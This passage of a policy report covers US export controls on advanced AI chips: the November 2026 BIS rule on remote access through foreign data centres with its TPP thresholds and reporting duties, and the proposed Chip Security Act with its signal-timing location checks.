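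BIS separately approved the UAE government and "certain companies" to receive AI chips and servers in the country without licences. It linked this to a May 2025 AI agreement in which the UAE promised to match its investments in domestic AI infrastructure with investments in the United States. Under the wording of the 2023 rule, moving the UAE to A:5 would have been enough to end the country-wide licence requirement for every buyer. BIS approved only some buyers, so it seems to have kept the requirement for the others.

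The announcement does not name the approved companies, and it mentions none of the chip inventories, customer lists or site visits that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required of large Emirati buyers. Holders of the approval do not have to apply for each shipment, so BIS also no longer receives the description of the buyer and its plans that an application contains. Chinese companies operating in the UAE should still need a licence under the headquarters test.

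## The rule of November 2026: present scope and reporting duties

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that was unlikely to get a licence for H200s in its own Malaysian data centre could rent them in someone else's. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. The article attributes this mainly to data centres that sold computing time to China, and partly to smuggling. BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* targets both the rentals and the smuggling, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made in foreign factories.

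The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with directing and writing it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes that wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

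### The limit on rented computing power

The new section 744.24 of the regulations requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The requirement also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides for them, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

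National Law Review estimates how much hardware it takes to pass the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At their peak rate, 758 H200s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule's control on models began. A company training a leading model would rent far more chips. But BIS also wants to limit who can run advanced models, and a few hundred chips can run a finished model for many users.

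The threshold counts only the computing power that restricted-country companies can use. A data centre with 100,000 chips but no such customers faces no limit under this control. WilmerHale expects more companies to reach the threshold than would have reached the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small purchases, which was more than twice as high. The comparison is loose because the older allowance counted everything a company bought in a year, whoever its customers were.

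TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't enter the calculation. Under the wording that the law firms quote, a Chinese firm that rents 800 H200s for a weekend takes the data centre over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, even though the second firm can do more than 400 times as much computing.

The rule is less clear about how to count several customers. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access that all covered companies receive, so two Chinese customers with 400 H200s each would count together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", which leaves some room for counting each customer separately, but an operator that relied on this reading would take a considerable risk.

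Linked data centres count as one. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, and a digital link is enough. If an operator runs 400 chips in Osaka and 400 in Seoul as one pool, a customer with access to the pool has access to 800. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted-country companies. Separation has little effect on such a customer if it only runs finished models, since each site can do that independently, but training one large model across unconnected sites is much harder.

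Using an intermediary does not avoid the control. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies it when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. For example, a Korean software firm that rents 800 H200s in Osaka to build a model for a Shanghai retailer could put the data centre over the threshold. The condition on providing models could also cover a foreign firm that trains its own model on rented chips and licenses it to a Chinese company. That may now create a licensing problem for the data centre, even though the same rule repealed the control on exporting model weights.

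The duty can also arise after delivery, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country. The duty falls on whoever owns or operates the chips, even if someone else imported them. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

The control still does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese firm that cannot rent 800 H200s in Osaka without a licence could rent the same number in Ohio without triggering this rule.

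### An example in Japan

Suppose a Japanese company has 5,000 H200s in Osaka and rents 700 of them to a Tokyo firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai. The tenant has access to 700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP, which is below the threshold. A year later the tenant asks for another 100 chips, which would bring the total to 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP. The Japanese company needs a licence before it hands over the 758th chip, which would take the total to 12,000,656 TPP.

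The company that sold the chips to the operator would usually not be involved. But if the tenant's contract already included an option on 800 chips when the seller shipped its chips, and the seller had seen that contract, BIS could argue that the seller knew of a high probability that the data centre would pass the threshold, and so needed the licence itself.

If the building holds only 1,200 chips, the 700 rented chips are still below 12 million TPP, but they make up 58 per cent of the site's computing power. BIS says that this already required a licence under an older provision, section 744.23(a)(3), which covers chips supplied "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS considers chips to be "for" such a company if the company is a data centre's only remote user or takes up more than half of the site's computing power.

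| H200s in the building | Rented to the Chinese-owned firm | TPP rented | Share of the building | New threshold passed? | Older test met, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 14% | No | No |
| 5,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 16% | Yes | No |
| 1,200 | 700 | 11.1 million | 58% | No | Yes |
| 1,200 | 800 | 12.7 million | 67% | Yes | Yes |

In a building with fewer than about 1,500 H200s, a single Chinese tenant takes up more than half the capacity before it reaches 12 million TPP. As BIS describes it, the older more-than-half test has no minimum size, so a tenant with nine of 16 chips would meet it.

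The older provision may also be harder on applicants. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for restricted-country companies operating outside their home countries, but it reviews applications under the new control case by case. If it applies the stricter policy to tenants, it would probably refuse the small site a licence to rent out 700 chips, yet consider the large site's application to rent out 800 on its merits.

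### Duties to collect and report

The rule creates or extends the following duties.

| Duty | Who must do it | When | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including their owners | Supplier of chips or servers | Before shipping to a foreign data centre | Supplier keeps it; BIS on request |
| Resolve any refusal or inability to answer | Supplier | Before shipping | Supplier keeps it; BIS on request |
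| Warn the buyer about later changes of use | Supplier | When shipping without a licence | Buyer |
| File to claim the exclusion for recommender systems | Exporter | To rely on the exclusion | BIS |
| Report sales to American-owned recipients in the five new countries | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | By the first business day of the next month | BIS |
| Apply for a licence to change the chips' use | Owner or operator of the data centre, or another party making the transfer | Before the change | BIS |
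| Apply to continue existing rentals | Data centre | Within 90 days of 19 November 2026 | BIS |
| Check a chip designer's location and ultimate parent | Foundry or packaging company | Before relying on the rules for that designer | Foundry or packaging company keeps it |

#### Customers and their owners

In May 2025, BIS suggested that suppliers ask cloud providers about their users. The new rule goes further. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain enough information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether a person or company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or a subsidiary of one, directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer.

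This question is wider than the licence requirement. The 12 million TPP threshold counts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. A Japanese games company with a 10 per cent shareholder in Shenzhen would not normally be included, but the checks should show the shareholder. BIS says it wants to stop companies from using restructurings and spin-offs to avoid the control. Holland & Knight think the wording may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

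The wording that the law firms quote sets no minimum ownership stake. The 2024 cloud proposal set the threshold at 25 per cent, unless an owner exercised substantial control, and the suspended Affiliates Rule uses 50 per cent. Read literally, the new standard would require a data centre to look for any Chinese shareholder in any publicly traded customer, which few could do reliably. Unless the final rule sets a minimum, suppliers will probably choose their own and hope BIS accepts it.

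A data centre may refuse to answer, perhaps because it has promised its customers confidentiality. Under the rule, refusing or "being unable" to provide enough information is a red flag, and the supplier is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the flag with other evidence, such as public ownership records or an auditor's visit. If it can't, it has to apply for a licence or drop the sale. Before November, an unresolved red flag could count as evidence of knowledge but did not create this presumption. The rule's wording includes no exception for a data centre that wants to help but is legally barred from disclosing the names.

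BIS does not automatically receive any of these customer lists. For H200 sales to China, by contrast, the January 2026 rule requires the licence application to list the intended remote users. The supplier of the Osaka data centre keeps the equivalent information in its own files, and BIS sees it only if it asks.

#### The notice to buyers

Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must tell the recipient that it will need one if it later uses the chips to give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. According to Jones Day, the notice must also say that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must get the licence. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review.

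The notice takes almost no effort to send, and it makes a claim of ignorance hard to believe. If the Osaka operator raises its tenant from 700 chips to 800, it cannot easily claim that it thought American law stopped applying once the chips left the United States. But the notice gives BIS no information. The rule has no equivalent of the half-yearly chip inventories and customer lists that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required from approved data centres, so BIS would learn of the extra 100 chips only from a licence application, a tip or an investigation.

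#### Recommender systems

The new control has one exclusion based on how the customer uses the chips. The exporter does not need a licence if the data centre provides computing power only for commercial recommender systems and the exporter files a report with BIS. The definition covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to sort or recommend things such as goods, services or videos, based on information such as a user's behaviour or past purchases. BIS considers these systems less of a threat than other AI.

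The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H200s in Osaka to decide which shoes to show each shopper, but it would lose the exclusion if it also used the chips at night to write product descriptions. The definition leaves out systems that generate new content, as Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) also points out. The data centre operator would need some way to notice the change, but it can see how busy its chips are more easily than what they are computing, so in many cases it will have to rely on the tenant's word.

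The exclusion is in section 744.24. None of the law firms describes it as applying to the older "for an entity" test, so a retailer that rents more than half of a small building may still create a licence requirement under that test, even if it uses the computing only for product recommendations.

### Five new countries and a monthly report

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of how the buyer will use them. BIS decides applications case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Most licence exceptions are unavailable. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national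 security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

BIS also warns governments that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system, and that it could put the companies involved on the Entity List. This gives Malaysian officials, for example, a reason to inspect local data centres that the United States could not easily inspect itself.

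According to Holland & Knight, the rule also imposes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only pre-approved parties. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention this requirement, but it is consistent with BIS's decision in July to approve only some Emirati buyers.

The requirement for the five countries does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Whoever makes such a sale or transfer must report it to BIS every month under the new section 743.10.

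Suppose the 1,200-chip data centre is in Johor, Malaysia, instead of Osaka, and belongs to a company in Denver. A server maker in Taipei sells it all the chips in 150 eight-chip servers on 9 December 2026. The report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | The server maker in Taipei and the data-centre company in Johor |
| Ultimate parents | The server maker's parent, if it has one, and the Denver company |
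| Ultimate destination | Johor, Malaysia |
| Additional end users | None, or possibly the Chinese-owned tenant |
| Control-list entry, down to the paragraph | 4A090.a |
| Product name and stock-keeping number | The server's model name and number |
| TPP | 15,832 per chip |
| Quantity | 150 servers |
| Transaction date | 9 December 2026 |

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, Monday 4 January 2027. A sale on 31 December would have had the same deadline, so the server maker needs to have the buyer's ownership details ready before it ships.

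BIS learns from this report where 1,200 chips went and who ultimately owns the buyer, but it may not learn who rents them. In export control, an "end user" is usually the party that receives the goods, and a tenant doesn't receive them. But BIS calls tenants "remote end users" elsewhere in the same rule, so a careful exporter that knew the Chinese-owned firm was renting the chips might list it.

American ownership removes only the country-based requirement. If the Johor site rents 800 chips to the Chinese-owned firm, it needs a licence under the data-centre control, just as the Osaka site did. If it rents out 700 of its 1,200 chips, it meets the older test as BIS interprets it. If the Denver company later sells 20 of the servers to another American-owned business in Kuala Lumpur, it has to file a monthly report of its own.

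The same purchase would need a licence if the buyer had a Japanese owner. BIS would receive a full application in advance instead of a few lines afterwards, and could refuse the licence. The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage over local and Japanese competitors in all five countries.

### Chips from foreign designers

The January 2025 foundry rule presumes that advanced logic chips are data-centre chips. Under that rule, a small designer with no special status could still have its chips made if the foundry or an approved packaging company attested that they had a low transistor count.

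The November rule removes this option if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in one of the five new countries or in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5. These designers generally need approved or authorised status. For example, a Malaysian company designs a camera chip with 12 billion transistors and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan on a 12-nanometre process. Until November, the foundry could attest to the low transistor count. Now it must treat the chip as a data-centre chip unless BIS has approved the designer, even if the chip would be of little use for training AI. In 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked for all chips below 10 billion transistors to be exempt.

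A new licence requirement reinforces this by covering advanced 3A090.a chips made for any designer that is neither approved nor authorised, whatever the destination. The Malaysian company therefore could not avoid it by having the finished chips delivered to Germany. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers headquartered outside Taiwan and BIS's main groups of partner countries, because they cannot qualify as authorised. The firm singles out Israel, a close American ally with a sizeable chip design industry.

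BIS says the change gives it oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. Much of this oversight will come from the detailed applications for approved status, which chip designers had no reason to file while they could rely on a transistor count.

### The repeal and the 90-day deadline

The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its special approvals for data centres, and its exceptions for allied companies and small purchases. BIS kept its older general programme for trusted buyers and a licence exception for manufacturing. The repeal also settled some doubts about which parts of the 2025 text still applied, because several parts had restated earlier BIS guidance.

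The old rules still apply to goods already on their way on 19 November if they arrive within 30 days. Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, but BIS seems to mean more than 12 million TPP.

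An operator that applies must describe its Chinese customers to BIS, so the deadline also gives BIS a one-time survey of the foreign data centres that serve them. Applying could expose an earlier licensing problem. Suppose the 1,200-chip site in Osaka has rented 800 chips to its Chinese-owned tenant since 2025. Its application would show that the tenant uses two-thirds of the site's chips, and BIS says that supplying chips for such a tenant already required a licence. The operator could instead cut the tenant to 757 chips and stay below the new threshold, but that would not fix the earlier problem.

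Each of these operators also has to choose before it knows the final rule. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and companies have asked for changes to interim rules in the past, but BIS has no duty to answer comments before the 90 days run out.

### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

BIS introduced the "for an entity" wording in October 2023. In November 2026 it wrote that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the restricted-country company receives the chips. BIS says the requirement also covers chips that such a company buys directly or indirectly, and chips in a data centre where the company is the main remote user. It advises companies to report themselves if they have broken the requirement.

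This reading is partly convincing, because "for" is a broader word than "to". If a Chinese group asks a Singaporean shell company to buy 1,000 H200s, install them and let nobody else use them, most people would say the shell company bought them for the group. A rule based only on the name on the delivery note would have been very easy to avoid.

The claim that majority tenants already needed a licence, whatever they were doing, is much weaker. The 2023 wording that Holland & Knight quote contains no percentage, and nothing in it suggests that a customer with 51 per cent of a data centre's computing power differs from one with 49 per cent. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. Its May 2025 guidance described a licence requirement for cloud providers' chips only where the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.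 That guidance would have been an obvious place to mention a requirement covering every majority rental, if one already existed.

Lawyers who advise the affected companies mostly share these doubts. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney writes that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. National Law Review treats the new reading as retroactive. The firms' clients would benefit from a narrower reading, but the firms' accounts match BIS's past guidance.

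A court would probably share some of the doubts. American courts accept an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is truly ambiguous, and are less willing to if the reading takes companies by surprise. But the question may never reach a court, because few companies that depend on BIS for licences want to sue it.

Companies take the advice on self-reporting seriously because of the size of the penalties. In 2026 Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million for supplying Huawei and its affiliates with about $72 million of sensors and software without the required licences. Bosch had disclosed the shipments itself. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over equipment worth about $126 million, which BIS describes as the maximum the statute allows. BIS mentions no disclosure in the second case. The cases differ in other ways too, but one penalty was half the value of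 the goods and the other was twice their value, and a supplier that has sold thousands of H200s to data centres with Chinese tenants has to guess which would apply to it.

This supplier also has reason not to report, since doing so would mean admitting to a violation that may not exist and identifying customers who thought they were acting lawfully. Shipments from late 2023 are still within the five-year record-keeping period, so the evidence should still exist if BIS investigates.

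### Does BIS have power over remote access?

The 2018 Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, but renting out a chip's computing capacity does not move the chip. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS seems to have thought it needed a new law. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as expanding BIS's authority to restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technologies such as AI chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the November rule.

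The bill is only modest evidence of what the 2018 Act means. Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot change what Congress enacted eight years earlier. BIS's request for the bill is stronger evidence, because agencies rarely seek a power they are sure they have.

BIS tried to avoid the problem by tying the new control to the hardware. Its case is strongest for new deliveries. If a supplier in Taipei ships 800 H200s to Osaka knowing that a Chinese-owned firm will use all of them, the supplier is re-exporting controlled goods. The shipment needs a licence because the firm will have remote access to the chips. BIS has long restricted exports based on their intended use, as it does with parts for Chinese supercomputers.

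Covering later changes is harder to justify. Suppose the operator buys its chips lawfully and takes on the Chinese-owned tenant two years later. BIS covers this case by relying on the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. The operator could answer that the end use is the same, since it bought the chips to rent out computing power and still does so from the same racks, and that only the customer has changed, who never takes possession of the chips. A court could reasonably decide this either way.

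The 90-day deadline has the least legal support. A data centre that has had the same Chinese tenant since 2024 may not have received any new chips, and its use of the old ones has not changed since the rule took effect. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would be exceptions to. BIS threatens future export restrictions, which suggests it may be relying more on its control over the operator's next purchase than on any power over the current rental. An operator that expects to buy newer American chips would probably apply for a licence even if it doubted the legal basis.

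A company would also have difficulty challenging the rule in court. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from the ordinary federal statute on judicial review of agencies, so the company would have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution.

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS power over remote access itself. The location of the chips would then matter much less, and BIS might be able to regulate the Chinese firm's rental in Ohio as well as the one in Osaka. But the Remote Access Security Act will lapse if it has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

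## Location checks built into chips and the Chip Security Act

The November 2026 rule relies on written information from sellers, data centres and their customers. If someone removes a server from its rack in Johor a month after delivery, no form will show it. The Chip Security Act would add a check, by inspection or by a signal from the chip, that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden country. By 5 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

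### How much smuggling there is

*Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, 2026) calls the illegal diversion of AI chips to China indisputable but its exact volume unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Across that range, smuggling could be anything from a minor problem to a serious gap in the controls.

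Estimates of chip smuggling to China start from indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, uses both in Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a plausible value for each uncertain quantity, such as the share of a suspect company's servers that went to China, adds up the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range. The method handles uncertainty about known cases well but is weaker on undetected smugglers, because the analyst has to guess how many there are.

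The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States. The company says it complies with export control law and will cooperate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

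The biggest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026 the Justice Department indicted several people connected with the company, including a co-founder. Prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that sent the servers on to China. At a rough price of $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, including the rest of the server, that would be 62,000 to 83,000 chips. This is about half the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024, though the alleged diversion may have lasted longer than a year.

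These are accusations, but they point to a weakness in customer checks. A seller's questions about a buyer only work if the seller wants true answers. If employees arranged the diversion themselves, BIS could have asked for the customer file and found nothing wrong with it. A location check built into the chip would not depend on those employees.

US authorities have already hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China, according to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*, which relays a Reuters report. The trackers help to build criminal cases, but they cover only shipments that officials already suspect.

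Location checks would also miss some kinds of diversion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. The chips were ordered from the factory, so no American designer was involved who could have built in a check. The January 2025 foundry rule addresses such orders.

Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the authorities and the press had found only a negligible amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already has. This argument has some merit, since the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 are over six times the median estimate of a year's smuggling. But smugglers can also supply the newer Blackwell chips, for which BIS still expects to refuse permission.

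### What the Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from Democrats. That version gave the Commerce Department only 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (text in ETO AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). Huizenga later rewrote it at least twice for the defence bill. The most detailed recent text is dated 28 June 2026 (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

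The June text covers chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z entries, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them abroad, and leaves chips inside the United States alone. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has illegally gone to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce names. Four kinds of mechanism qualify:

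- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of them, or from another company that Commerce considers reliable
- a signal exchanged between the chip and a trusted server, using software or firmware (the low-level code that runs a device)
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

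A company could therefore comply without its chips sending any signal, if Commerce allowed it. Commerce could also set different terms by region and by company. For example, it might accept annual statements from a big American cloud provider in Germany but require signals from a small operator's chips in Malaysia.

If the President signed the bill on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by mid-July 2027, propose regulations by mid-September and issue a final rule by 20 December 2027.

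The changes since the previous summer mostly give Commerce more discretion, as a comparison with Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, shows:

| Subject | August 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the checks | One year | One year |
| What a check must show | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has illegally gone to a country of concern |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | The final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks and evidence of tampering |
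| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require any improvement that its study identifies | Commerce may require them |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |

What a check must show changed between the August draft and the June text. If a Malaysian company sold its servers to an unapproved buyer in Thailand, the August draft would have required a licence holder that learned of the sale to report it. The June text would not necessarily cover the sale, because Thailand is not a country of concern unless Commerce designates it as one.

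The June text also ties the requirement to what Commerce recommends in its own report, so the department could require little if it recommended little. The version that a House committee passed in March had called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

The study of further mechanisms would be due within two years of the bill becoming law, and Commerce would repeat it every year for three more years. It would cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method of stopping "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. For each method, Commerce would have to estimate the cost, the effect on performance, the security holes it might introduce and the cost of defeating it at scale. If Commerce then wanted to require a mechanism, it would have another two years to do so. On the same hypothetical timetable, the first such requirement could come as late as December 2030.

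In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the deadlines are too long and that audits need to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The point about audits seems right, because an operator that knows the inspector comes every March can borrow servers that month to show the inspector. The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in the regulations.

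### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0, according to legislative records in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) mentions a voice vote. The records are probably right about the final vote because they give a recorded tally.

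Neither chamber has passed the Chip Security Act as a standalone bill. Its supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks's office republished, reported that by mid-July the Senate's version was due to include the chip security bill and two other bills on China and chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act.

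The Megaspeed affair then helped advance all three. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a woman who had been a Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the three bills had changed little and that the negotiators expected to release the package within days. Both chambers still have to pass it and the President has to sign it.

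*Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story in The Standard, describes a duty for companies to report suspected diversion. The June text left it to Commerce whether to require this. The published package should settle whether companies must report.

### How signal timing locates a chip

Satellite navigation is the obvious way to find a chip, but its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The main alternative uses the network connection that the chip already has:

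1. The operator of the system sets up "landmark" servers at known addresses.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
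5. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. So:

Maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 8 milliseconds means the chip is within 800 kilometres of the server. Suppose BIS has approved a chip for Johor and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

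A slow reply shows much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because busy networks, indirect cable routes and slow software all add delay. A chip in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to reply on a bad day and look as if it were in Shenzhen. The landmark therefore sends several requests and keeps the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. A genuine reply can't arrive sooner than physics allows, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea from a policy research institute, describes the method as hard to fake. This holds only while the secret key stays inside the chip.

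Radio links are faster than fibre. Their signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen could take about 17 milliseconds. A careful operator would use this higher speed in the formula, which widens the 800-kilometre circle to 1,200 kilometres. This makes no difference in Johor, because China lies far outside both circles.

A loose time limit would matter a great deal in Taiwan. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, so a reply from Fuzhou could arrive in 2.5 milliseconds. A landmark in Taipei with an 8-millisecond limit would accept chips located in much of south-eastern China. The system needs tighter limits and closer landmarks near places of concern. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy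 worldwide.

Location checks work on existing hardware. Researchers have demonstrated them on Nvidia H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that Nvidia could add them with a firmware update and that this would probably not take much work.

IAPS expected a software system for location verification to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Two years later, CSET described the cost of location verification as feasible but non-trivial. The estimates probably cover different things, since CSET's preferred system also uses inspectors, who cost more than servers, to follow up suspicious results in person.

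CSET also suggests that companies first try out their own methods of checking location, and that BIS could later mandate the best one. Under its proposal, a single body would know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. A third party certified by BIS would operate the landmarks so that chip makers didn't have to check up on their own customers.

### What a location check cannot show

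Timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes this figure to CSET. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, so the landmark has to separate travel time from processing time very precisely. The check cannot distinguish between two data centres on the same industrial estate. Parts of Johor are so close to Singapore that it might not reveal which country a chip is in.

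Location checks also cannot identify who is using a chip. When the Japanese operator in the previous section's example increases its Chinese-owned tenant's allocation from 700 chips to 800, the operator needs a licence, but every chip is still in Osaka and passes every check. If South-East Asia's chip imports serve rentals more than smuggling, as National Law Review suggested, location checks address the smaller of the two routes.

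A chip's reply to a location check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American firm or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that location data would need a vast apparatus around it to be useful. This is a fair objection if the goal is to find out who benefits from the chip. But the time the reply takes provides most of what is needed to tell whether a chip meant for Singapore has gone to Shenzhen. The limit also benefits legitimate customers, because the check doesn't expose their data.

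The hardest result to interpret is a chip that doesn't reply. It may be broken, in storage, in a facility kept off the internet for security, or in China. If the system covered a million chips and one in 200 was silent at any time for innocent reasons, BIS would have 5,000 false leads to separate from any real smuggling. Audits are the likely solution for sites that are deliberately offline, and CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the bill, cites this as a reason for letting companies choose the method.

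CSET is lukewarm about location verification overall. It expects the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. That seems about right, because a smuggler can buy a chip that no longer responds to location checks but can't easily hide that it is missing.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

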